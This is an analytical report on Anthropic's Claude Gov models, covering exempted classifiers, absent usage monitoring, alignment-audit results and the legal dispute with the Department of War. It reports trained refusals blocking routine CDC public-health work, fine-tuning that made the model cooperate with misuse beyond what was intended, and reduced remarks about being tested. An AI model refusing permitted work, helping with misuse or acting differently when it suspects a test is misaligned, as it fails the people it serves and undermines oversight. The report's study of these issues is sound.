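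The number of users matters too. Suppose one user in a million would try to get help with a biological weapon. A public service with 20 million users would have 20 such people, and safeguards that stopped 95% of them would leave one. A classified network with 50,000 users and no safeguards would have an average of 0.05. On these invented figures, the public service would still have 20 times as many unstopped users as the classified network.

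The real rates could be quite different. Cleared staff are probably less likely than the public to want such a weapon, but some have scientific training or access to laboratories, so a malicious insider could be more dangerous than a typical amateur. The example shows only that a model with weaker filters isn't necessarily riskier overall.

The defense is weaker on monitoring. Anthropic exempts some ordinary customers from its classifiers after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed the Usage Policy. It then monitors how they use the model. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on if it finds misuse. With Claude Gov, Anthropic can check the organization in advance, but it can't monitor the users or restore a safeguard.

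Anthropic judged it unlikely that an attacker would exploit an exemption by getting approved as a trusted customer or stealing a trusted customer's credentials, partly because it monitors usage and looks for leaked credentials. A closed network makes stolen credentials less useful to an outsider. But when the attacker is an authorized user, Anthropic's argument depends on usage monitoring, which it doesn't have for Claude Gov.

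The exemptions for ordinary customers are also narrower. Anthropic describes them as "targeted" and as covering "certain classifier actions". On Claude Gov, no safeguard outside the model blocks anything, whatever the user's work. Reduced safeguards are harder to justify for every user than for the few who need them, though an agency could reasonably argue that sorting its users by need would be impractical.

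The provision does not require Anthropic to do the monitoring itself. If the Department kept logs, had someone review the risk scores and promised to report serious incidents, Anthropic might reasonably have concluded that the assurance was equivalent. But version 2.2 requires Anthropic to "demonstrate" that the alternative controls are good enough, so it could not simply have assumed this.

A genuine decision under this provision should have left records. The most useful ones would be:

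- a Safeguards Report that covers Claude Gov, with the approval of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer
- written criteria that explain why an agency, and each group of its staff, counted as trusted
- contract terms that require the Department or its contractors to keep logs, review the risk scores and tell Anthropic about misuse
- the document on third-party environments, if it covers classified networks
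- evidence of the annual re-approval that version 2.2 requires for ASL-3 safeguards

There should also be a record of the Responsible Scaling Officer's review of the safeguards before delivery. Anthropic promised this review before it deployed a model with significantly different behavior or put an existing model in a new kind of product. Claude Gov fits both descriptions, since Anthropic trained it to refuse less and supplies it for networks that the company can't access.

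Some of these documents may exist. Anthropic says it has documented its safeguards in third-party environments but keeps the details confidential. That documentation could address classified networks carefully, or it could cover only commercial clouds such as Amazon's and Google's.

If Anthropic could not make the case for equivalent assurance, version 2.2 let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures, but these had to provide the same level of assurance. Anthropic's examples include blocking answers and making automated monitoring more sensitive, and neither would work with a monitor that can't block answers and whose scores Anthropic can't read. The last resort was to replace the model with a less capable one, which on a classified network would have required the customer's cooperation.

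### The refusals at the CDC

The CDC's trouble with commercial Claude in 2025 shows how Anthropic can adjust access for a single agency. The fix may have taken some time. The August 2026 order quotes an email Anthropic sent to the Department of War between December 2025 and early March 2026, in which Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved".

The refusals could have come from the ASL-3 classifiers or from the model itself. The classifiers screen for biological weapons, and the CDC's work on dangerous diseases could have triggered them. But Anthropic also trains its ASL-2 models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons. The order doesn't name the model, describe the prompts or identify the safeguard.

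The remedy depends on the cause. Anthropic could have exempted the CDC from a classifier under the trusted-user provision, but to address trained refusals, it would have needed to change the model's instructions or offer a different model.

Either way, the incident supports part of the case for Claude Gov. A question about a virus may be alarming from an anonymous user but routine from a public health agency, so applying the same safeguards to both would be a mistake. The court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

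The comparison is limited because Anthropic can loosen a real-time safeguard on a commercial model, watch what happens and tighten it again, but can't do that with a delivered copy of Claude Gov.

### Did the exceptions cover only ASL-2 models?

On the help page about its usage-policy exceptions, Anthropic says that "at this time" the policy applies only to models at ASL-2. If this statement were reliable, it would mean that every model the Department used under looser terms was an ASL-2 model and that the ASL-3 safeguards never applied to Claude Gov. The statement was still on the page in the version of March 16, 2026, about ten months after Opus 4 came out.

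The page may be out of date. Anthropic introduced the limit in June 2024, when all its models were at ASL-2 and the limit excluded none of them. The page also refers to models that "are at" ASL-2, which fits the first version of the RSP, where an ASL could describe a model. Since October 2024, the term has officially referred only to a set of safeguards. Three weeks before the date on the page, Anthropic had replaced the whole system of safety levels.

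The main objection is that someone appears to have revised the page to add the ban on domestic surveillance, and the page is dated one week after Anthropic sued the Department. Anthropic had reason at that time to check every public statement about military use carefully. Still, whoever added the ban may have been thinking about the lawsuit and overlooked a technical sentence about safety levels.

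Alternatively, the sentence may have been accurate because Anthropic supplied only ASL-2 models under these contracts. The first Claude Gov model fits this explanation, as do the report that Anthropic used a Sonnet model and the release of Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Such a policy would also have been sensible, because an agency with looser contract terms, fewer refusals and no blocking would at least not have had a model that might help an amateur build a biological weapon.

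But as Anthropic's commercial models improved, this policy would have left national security customers further behind private ones, and the Department would have had good reason to complain. If Anthropic did refuse to supply stronger models for this reason, it is surprising that the refusal didn't come up in a public dispute about the limits it placed on the military.

It is also possible that Anthropic supplied an ASL-3 model under looser terms and left its help page unchanged. The page was already unreliable about the Department's contract. The Usage Policy's clause on government contracts doesn't mention safety levels, so such a deal would have contradicted the help page but not the policy.

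This explanation requires an ASL-3 Claude Gov model, and there is no direct evidence that one existed before March 2026. Reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos make such a model more plausible in the following months, since baseline safeguards would hardly have been enough for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. But these reports came out after the date on the page, and by then the RSP was no longer based on safety levels.

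The first two explanations are compatible, and the most likely account of 2025 combines them. In that account, Anthropic forgot about an old sentence, which happened to remain true because the Department was using Sonnet models at ASL-2. Each Claude Gov model's version number and delivery date would be enough to test this. Neither shows how an agency uses the model, although the Department might still consider them sensitive.

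### The Security Standard

The ASL-3 Security Standard was probably less of a problem for Claude Gov. It requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal the weights, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle the weights. Classified networks are designed to keep out more capable attackers. In version 2.2, Anthropic suggests storing the weights on an isolated network as one interim measure, and its May 2025 report says the company may eventually need to cut its own weights off from outside networks altogether.

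The standard also applies to outside companies that host an ASL-3 model. Anthropic says they must have equivalent controls, such as role-based access limits, protection against insiders, audit logs and regular penetration testing. The Department's contractors may well have had all of these, but the August 2026 order doesn't list the controls around the weights, so compliance with this standard is also unknown.

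The exclusions matter more for Claude Gov than for a commercial model. The standard doesn't cover attacks by foreign governments that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Version 2.2, which took effect the same month as ASL-3, also excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Before that, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

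Anthropic's reason for excluding foreign governments from the threats its ASL-3 Security Standard covers is that an ASL-3 model shouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. That may be right about weapons, but a foreign intelligence service could have other reasons to steal Claude Gov. It might want to learn how American analysts use the model, or to recover secret material from the weights if Anthropic trained it on any. Anthropic could have met the standard in full without showing that it could stop foreign spies or the insiders who work for them, who are the most likely people to steal a model from a classified network.

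## What did Anthropic disclose about these models?

Anthropic published almost nothing about the safety of Claude Gov until late February 2026. It then named the base model of the main version, summarized a test of its behavior, and acknowledged that it did not require classifiers on the model or monitor how agencies used it. The lawsuit that began about two weeks later revealed the date of first use, the contract terms, and the details of the monitor. Anthropic isn't known to have said who approved any of the models or what the earlier ones were based on.

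The February disclosure also shows that at least one Claude Gov model came under ASL-3, although most of the indirect evidence pointed to ASL-2.

### What Anthropic promised to disclose

In versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to publish key information about how it evaluates and deploys its models, leaving out sensitive details. It also promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more protection than ASL-2, and to give staff a way to report possible breaches of the policy.

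These promises didn't clearly require Anthropic to tell the public about Claude Gov. In the policy's footnote on limited deployments, Anthropic expected to share evaluation details with a government body instead of publishing them. It could therefore have kept its promises by privately informing the government that was buying the model. It isn't known whether Anthropic did so.

In its Transparency Hub, a web page on its voluntary commitments, Anthropic also promises a system card with each new "model family". The promise appears in both the August 2025 edition (Anthropic (2025)) and the July 2026 edition (Anthropic (2026)). A custom version of an existing model isn't a new family, so Anthropic could skip a system card for Claude Gov without breaking the promise.

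Since version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic has disclosed information about these models mainly through its Risk Reports. The policy doesn't clearly require the reports to cover Claude Gov, but the first one, *Risk Report* (February 2026), considers "all of our models" and discusses Claude Gov by name.

### The February 2026 Risk Report

According to the Risk Report, the "current primary Claude Gov model" was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had lightly fine-tuned to refuse less in classified government settings. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so this model is newer than the one the Department of War began using in March 2025 and the ones Anthropic announced that June.

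Anthropic gives every derivative the same ASL designation as the model it comes from. The main Claude Gov model was derived from Sonnet 4.5, an ASL-3 model, so it was ASL-3 too. In March 2026, Anthropic's help page still limited the usage-policy exceptions to ASL-2 models, but that wording was almost certainly out of date.

Agencies were probably using this model before version 2.2 of the RSP expired on February 24, since Anthropic called it the current primary version within days of that date. If so, the detailed ASL-3 requirements of version 2.2 applied to it. Anthropic never had to report publicly on whether it met those requirements, because the Risk Report assesses every model under version 3.0, even if an earlier policy was in force when the model was released.

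According to the report, Anthropic reconciled Claude Gov with ASL-3 by exempting it from the classifiers that ASL-3 models normally run with. The report justifies the exemption on the grounds that users need a Secret or Top Secret clearance, which involves initial and continuing vetting, and can reach the model only on isolated, government-accredited networks from secure locations.

The Claude Gov exemption is unusually broad. The other large one, for a life sciences company, allows up to 10,000 exemptions, and the rest cover a few hundred users in total. Anthropic is willing to provide Claude Gov to as many authorized users as it has capacity for, and it notes that millions of people hold the necessary clearances. It doesn't disclose how many of them use the model.

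Vetting and secure access are among the substitute controls that version 2.2 suggested. Anthropic doesn't mention the others, such as monitoring and logging, when it justifies the exemption. In an appendix listing its models, it says of Claude Gov's users that "we do not currently monitor usage".

Anthropic also tested the model's alignment. It used an automated audit, in which one AI model acts as an investigator and draws the tested model into simulated situations, and another scores the behavior. Because of infrastructure limitations, the setup was somewhat simpler than the one for its newest commercial model, but Anthropic considered it about as capable for this purpose. It reported four results for Claude Gov:

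- The model cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, in some cases beyond the behavior Anthropic had meant to change.
- Measures of deception and sabotage changed little or not at all.
- Many measures of the model's character and welfare got slightly worse, but stayed within the range of earlier models.
- The model remarked less often that it might be in a test.

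The first result confirms the main risk of fine-tuning a model to refuse less, which is that the effect spreads. Anthropic did not consider it highly relevant to sabotage, the danger it was assessing, because a model commits sabotage on its own initiative. It acknowledged that the result might matter for misuse by people. Classifiers are meant to reduce such misuse, but Claude Gov's users didn't have to go through any.

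Anthropic gives no figures for these results, so readers can't tell whether the rate of cooperation with misuse rose from, say, 1% to 2% or from 10% to 60%. An increase of the first size would call for a very different response than one of the second.

The timing of the test is also unclear. The investigator was a version of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, so the test probably took place around then or later. If agencies had received the Sonnet 4.5 version earlier that autumn, Anthropic ran the test when it could no longer withdraw the model.

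The report has much less information about other Claude Gov models. In the appendix, Anthropic lists their alignment as "unknown". It describes the abilities of all Claude Gov models as "presumably similar to underlying base models", which suggests that Anthropic inferred these abilities from tests of the base models. This is hard to reconcile with its June 2025 claim of equally rigorous testing, unless that claim referred to other kinds of tests.

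Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this when its policy didn't clearly require it to. But the facts are easy to miss because they are spread across a 104-page document, with the test result on page 54, the exemption from classifiers on page 70, and the lack of monitoring on page 103. A reader has to combine them to see that Anthropic had weakened the model's refusals more than it intended, required no classifiers to catch the resulting answers, and wasn't monitoring what people asked.

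### What other documents disclose

Anthropic's other safety documents add very little. Anthropic says in the Risk Report that it had not previously published alignment results for this model, which would mean that its earlier system cards and sabotage reports contain none.

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (Anthropic, 2025) concentrates on Claude Opus 4. The February 2026 Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 mainly covers harm that results from the model's own actions and leaves out cases where people intentionally do harm, so Claude Gov's greater willingness to help with misuse would have been outside its scope.

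| Document | Date | What it discloses about Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov announcement | June 2025 | Intended differences and a general claim about testing; no results |
| Transparency Hub | August 2025 | Nothing in its sections on risk assessment and public reporting |
| Pilot sabotage report | 2025 | No alignment results, by Anthropic's later account |
| System cards for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | September 2025 to February 2026 | No alignment results, by Anthropic's later account |
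| Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No alignment results, by Anthropic's later account |
| Risk Report | February 2026 | Base model, safety level, exemption from classifiers, lack of monitoring and a summary of one test |
| Transparency Hub | July 2026 | No mention |
| RSP change log | Latest entry August 2026 | No mention |

Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026, covering the period up to July 15. Press coverage focused on the report's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) highlighted the disclosure that the classifiers against biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

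Because Anthropic published such an embarrassing lapse, it is less likely to hide a similar problem with Claude Gov. But the lapse was already about nine months old when the February report came out. A Risk Report can cover only what Anthropic has noticed, and Anthropic has few ways to notice a problem on a classified network. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) praised the August report for revealing things Anthropic could have kept to itself, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

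### What became public through the lawsuit

The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives much of the information that the Risk Report left out. Anthropic's June 2025 announcement said agencies were already using Claude Gov, and the order dates the Department's first use to March 2025. It also describes the limited monitor and the wider terms of use, including offensive cyber operations.

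According to the August 2026 order, Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts or the monitor's risk scores at all. This goes further than the Risk Report, whose statement "We do not currently monitor usage" could have led a reader to assume that Anthropic could start monitoring if it became worried.

The order's account of Claude Gov comes almost entirely from one sworn declaration that Anthropic filed (docket no. 166-4). Judge Lin cites it for the date of first use, the monitor, the terms, and the Department's testing. The declaration is most likely by Thiyagu Ramasamy, whose testimony also described the fine-tuned Sonnet model.

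Anthropic had an incentive to understate its access to deployed models in the declaration, because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage them. But having little access is awkward for Anthropic's safety policy, and the government had strong reason to contest the declaration's claims if they were false. It did not, so they are probably reliable.

Without the dispute over military use, Anthropic would have had no reason to explain publicly how it delivers Claude Gov or what it can see after delivery. The lawsuit may not produce more evidence. According to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), the district court closed *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* on August 27. The Ninth Circuit appeal was still open in October, but appeals courts generally work from the evidence already in the record.

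### Does secrecy justify the gaps?

Some secrecy about Claude Gov is legitimate. A list of the tasks analysts give it could reveal what an agency is investigating. Customers may also have a contractual right to confidentiality, and an agency might avoid a supplier that published details of its systems.

There is a security argument for withholding technical facts as well. If a foreign intelligence service knows that Claude Gov is based on Sonnet 4.5, it can buy access to the commercial model and look for weaknesses the two share. If it knows that no classifier blocks answers, it knows that an agent with network access would face fewer obstacles. Test results that show where refusals have become weakest would be even more useful to the service.

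These arguments are good reasons to withhold detailed results but much weaker reasons to withhold a minimal public record. That record could list the base model, its safety level, whether Anthropic assessed the custom version separately, and who approved it. None of this would reveal how an agency uses the model.

Anthropic's conduct supports this view. In February 2026, it published most of that record for one model, along with the more sensitive fact that it required no classifiers. It marked two redactions in the passage on Claude Gov's alignment test and said both were to protect intellectual property. Elsewhere in the report, it attributes redactions to public safety, so it was prepared to give different reasons where they applied.

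Customer confidentiality had also become a weak argument by then. That month, Amodei (2026) said publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first AI company to provide custom models for national security customers. He named the Department as a customer, described Claude as "extensively deployed" there, and gave examples of its uses. Those examples arguably reveal more about the Department's work than a model's version number would.

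The table shows how much of the minimal record is public.

| Item | Version based on Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier Claude Gov models |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Public | Not public |
| Safety level | ASL-3, inherited from the base model | ASL-2 for the model of March 2025, by implication |
| Separate alignment test | Yes, summarized without figures | "Unknown" |
| Separate tests of dangerous abilities | None reported; Anthropic presumes similarity to the base model | None reported; same presumption |
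| Who approved it | Not public | Not public |

The last row would be the easiest to fill in. Anthropic could state that its Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a Claude Gov model on a certain date, under a certain version of the policy, without revealing anything about the model. The company would also face consequences if that statement turned out to be false.

### Who could check?

The Responsible Scaling Officer is in the best position to check, because they oversee compliance and can ask for any internal assessment. Learning how an agency uses Claude Gov would require a security clearance, but reading Anthropic's own safety assessment probably would not, unless the model or its tests involved classified material. However, the officer works for Anthropic and helps make the decisions that an outsider would want to examine.

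Other employees can report possible violations of the RSP through an anonymous channel, and a revised policy that Anthropic published in March 2026 also lets them make informal inquiries. But an employee first has to know enough to suspect a violation. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had its regular internal clearance. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, it has to share them with only 200 employees, though it may include more.

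The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive the Risk Reports. The Trust is more independent than the board because its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. National security expertise is one criterion for choosing them. The Trust can elect board members, and since April 2026 it has also had the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of a Risk Report, and approve the choice of reviewers. The trustees could use these powers to ask for the Claude Gov assessments, but it isn't known whether they have.

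Outside reviewers can read what the public version leaves out, including the redacted notes on Claude Gov. But version 3.4 lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one evaluates each part. This could be a problem because the evidence about Claude Gov is scattered. A sabotage specialist might read that the model cooperates more with misuse, while a biological weapons specialist reads that it runs without classifiers, and neither would necessarily connect the two.

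Outsiders could also test the model itself. Anthropic ran its audit with its own tools, so it probably has a copy of Claude Gov outside the agencies' networks. The government testing bodies that already work with Anthropic could examine that copy for dangerous abilities without seeing anything an analyst has typed. The Risk Report doesn't focus on nuclear risks, but it says Anthropic works closely with the Department of Energy on them. Experts there with security clearances could check whether the model's training for government use had added relevant knowledge.

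None of these people can learn from Anthropic how agencies use Claude Gov, because Anthropic doesn't know. This affects the company's argument that Claude poses little risk of sabotage, which assumes that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could sway high-stakes decisions. Anthropic says it would reconsider if it found credible evidence to the contrary. For Claude Gov, that evidence would have to come from the agencies, their contractors or someone who leaks it.

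## Who can enforce the limits once a model is on a classified network?

Once Claude Gov is on a classified network, only the customer can reliably enforce the limits. The August 2026 order calls the Department of War's limits purely contractual, because Anthropic can't enforce them technically or directly see how the Department uses the model. Anthropic can still invoke the contract, train refusals into the model, rely on the agency's own lawyers and overseers, or withhold the next version. In the fall of 2025, the Department told Anthropic to remove all the limits. Anthropic refused to drop two, but none of these measures could make the Department keep them.

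### What a contract can do

To enforce its terms, Anthropic would have to learn of a breach, prove it, and find a remedy that did some good.

Anthropic would probably learn of a breach from someone else. The partners whose platforms carry Claude agreed to the usage policy and may see more than Anthropic does, but they have business with the Department to protect. If they said nothing, Anthropic would depend on a leak or a news report. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. Amodei said that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

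Proving a violation would be even harder, because most of the evidence would be classified. Some Anthropic staff have security clearances, but a clearance doesn't entitle them to read an operation's records.

Contract remedies are also a poor fit. Damages compensate a party to the contract for its losses, but the people harmed by unlawful surveillance would not be parties. Anthropic could end the contract, but a delivered model is static and would keep running until someone in the government or at a contractor removed it.

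The contract still had some force. The Department spent months trying to negotiate the limits away rather than signing the terms and ignoring them, which suggests it didn't consider a limit meaningless just because nobody could observe it. Anthropic also isn't known to have accused it of breaking the terms. A large organization with many lawyers usually tries to keep its contracts, and its contractors have reason to worry about their own liability. A contractual limit can therefore restrain a customer that intends to comply, but it does little to prevent deliberate violations.

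### What trained refusals can do

The model's refusals are Anthropic's only protection that works inside the classified network without anyone's cooperation. They are badly suited to enforcing the two disputed limits, because the model has only the information a user gives it.

No single prompt would show Claude that an agency was breaking the ban on mass surveillance of Americans. An analyst might ask Claude to summarize one person's movements, which could be a legitimate task, but ten thousand such requests could add up to mass surveillance. Claude would also need information on whether each person was American and what legal authority the analyst had.

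Lethal autonomous warfare raises a similar problem. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes a system that identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches a weapon. If Claude only identified the target, it might be unable to tell whether a person would approve the strike or another program would carry it out. A model that refused every request to identify a military vehicle would be useless for much ordinary intelligence work.

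A supplier that tries to enforce its terms by training a model to refuse may also give the Department a legal reason to exclude it. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Department's exclusion of Anthropic, it pointed to restrictions the company had trained into Claude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Department feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found that fear reasonable, whatever Anthropic's intentions.

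A separate safeguard on the network could in principle look for patterns across many prompts. OpenAI reportedly agreed to a "safety layer" when it made a deal with the Department in February 2026. According to the August 2026 order, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticizing a rival, and the order doesn't explain how the layer would work. But Anthropic wasn't offering much of a technical alternative, since Claude Gov's own monitor could not block anything.

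### What the agency's own overseers can do

Unlike Anthropic, an agency's lawyers, inspectors general, congressional committees and the courts can demand records. But they mainly enforce the law and the agency's rules, and a vendor's terms may be stricter than either. The Defense Department can also change some of those rules itself, such as its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, because the directive is a policy and not a statute.

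The Department's treatment of Anthropic gives some evidence of how well internal checks work under pressure. One of the laws it used requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Judge Lin found that the six identical notices Pete Hegseth sent to congressional committees did not discuss any such measures. The Department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

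These lapses show that officials may skip a safeguard when their superior has already announced the result. They aren't evidence that the Department would spy on Americans illegally, because surveillance law is very different from procurement rules and has its own courts and committees.

### What withholding the next model can do

Anthropic can refuse to supply a new version, which gives it leverage because a model that isn't updated falls behind as competitors improve. But refusing takes months to have much effect, and it does nothing about the copies already in use.

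The government can also pressure a company to drop its limits. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth warned that the Department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential for national defense. According to the August 2026 order, he meant to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. The Department never did so, and no court has decided whether the law could force a company to supply a model on terms it rejects.

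Withholding works only if the customer has no good substitute. At the same meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities but said he could choose from many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns as Anthropic.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum that requires similar wording in any Department contract for AI services.

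Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei defended both bans in emails to Michael between December and March.

On autonomous warfare, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic worried partly that Claude might mistakenly collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, if an agency lawfully bought the location records of a million people, a team of analysts could study only a few of them closely, but an AI system could profile every one. Each step might be legal even if Congress never considered the combined result.

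The Department argued that the law already limits what it can do and that a private company shouldn't add its own limits. In his March 2026 memorandum, Michael objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Department, makes a more measured argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system and then reserving control over its lawful military uses, because commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do with it.

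Anthropic's case is stronger on autonomous weapons than on surveillance. A manufacturer often knows the limits of its product better than the buyer does, and Hegseth himself called the company's concerns "understandable". This argument may weaken as models improve. The surveillance argument depends much less on Claude's reliability and rests on a judgment that the law is inadequate. The Department can fairly reply that changing the law is up to Congress, but that doesn't oblige a company to sell a product for a use it considers wrong.

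Both sides were asking for trust. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Department's principle of lawful use, but Anthropic had no way to check whether the Department followed it. The Department later said it could not trust Anthropic to supply an honest model, partly because nobody can fully inspect how a model works.

### Would Anthropic have had a veto?

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he traced the demand to a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of its red lines.

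Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy. She understood the call as a way for the Department to get more permission than the contract gave it. Without the offer, the use would still have been forbidden.

The Department's objection still has some merit, because asking a company for an exception during an attack is a bad way to make a military decision. An executive would have had to decide within minutes, probably with little information, and the situation would have been worse if nobody answered the commander's call.

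But Anthropic could not have enforced this veto, because it had no way to block a use or to find out that the Department had gone ahead without calling. The arrangement would have constrained only officials who chose to follow the contract.

### The question about a military operation

The best-known incident in the dispute began, according to Michael, when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the Department's suppliers of operational software.

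The August 2026 order doesn't name the operation, and the government's record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, about law or ethics, or about something else. Axios reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude in its intervention in Venezuela, but that doesn't establish that the executive was asking about Venezuela. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and the government didn't dispute that Amodei had told the Department before the sanctions that Anthropic didn't object to the use.

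The D.C. Circuit took a more serious view, writing that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. According to Steptoe's account of the ruling, Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. But in his own memorandum, Michael called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, which is hard to reconcile with a real conflict over the contract.

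Whatever the executive meant, the incident shows how little a supplier can do to check on its customer. Anthropic can't see the prompts, so asking a partner is one of the few ways it could learn how the Department uses Claude. The Department then cited the question as evidence that Anthropic was a security risk, which may discourage other suppliers from asking.

### The sanctions

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. The day before the deadline, Amodei said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He also acknowledged that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had repeatedly offered in private to help move the Department to another vendor.

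At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't cooperate during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. That ban would have covered business unrelated to the military, and the government later conceded that no statute authorized it.

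The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies quickly ordered staff to stop using Claude, although they had no part in the argument about weapons. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

Insisting on a limit can also be expensive for a supplier. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic could afford a long legal fight, but a smaller company might have given in.

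### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the Department had relied on two supply chain laws, according to Lawfare. In California, Judge Lin blocked the sanctions in her case on March 26, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that this left contractors unable to use Anthropic's models on defense contracts, despite the California ruling.

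The final rulings conflict in their results more than in their reading of the law:

| | Judge Lin, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the risk must involve bad intent | Yes | No |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
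| Constitutional claims | Anthropic won on free speech and due process | Anthropic lost on both |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Judge Lin's conclusion that the law before her requires a bad motive, but it read the other law more broadly. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought both laws require malicious intent.

The rulings differ most on why the government acted. Judge Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time, including Michael's complaint that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That is strong evidence that public criticism affected the decision. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is also plausible, since the dispute was about a contract term, but it doesn't easily account for the broader sanctions on civilian agencies and private business, which were the subject of the California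 case.

Neither ruling requires the Department to accept Anthropic's limits. Judge Lin wrote that the Department is free to choose its AI vendor. Her order protects Anthropic from punishment for speaking out, but it still lets agencies lawfully end their contracts with the company.

The D.C. Circuit's decision could affect other companies. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that the government could use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A supplier could then lose its defense business for keeping a limit, even one it had disclosed from the start.

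The litigation isn't over. Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending in mid-November. Both sides had agreed to pause the government's Ninth Circuit appeal of the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government isn't known to have appealed the August judgment.

### Has the Department stopped using Claude?

The Department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael said in June that the transition was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives September 30 as the Department's deadline for ending all activity that involved Anthropic. In early October, the BBC reported that the Department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and removed them from its Maven system.

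That may be too broad, given reports earlier in the year that the National Security Agency, part of the Department, was using Mythos.

Anthropic would have to take the Department's word that every copy is gone, because it can't check. It is also unclear whether the two bans would still apply to a copy that remained after the contracts ended.

### What the dispute means for other exceptions

When Anthropic can't observe how an agency uses Claude, its restrictions hold only as long as the agency agrees to them. The Department worked under the two bans for about two years and then withdrew its consent. Anthropic could give in or lose the customer, and neither option would have kept the limits in place.

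Because Anthropic can't see what an agency does with a model on a classified network, its choice of agencies matters more than the wording of their contracts. Its criteria for granting an exception, such as outside oversight and a willingness to keep up a dialogue, are sensible for this situation. But a new administration can change an agency's leaders and policies while the model stays on its network, and the Department's reaction to one executive's question shows how quickly a dialogue can break down.

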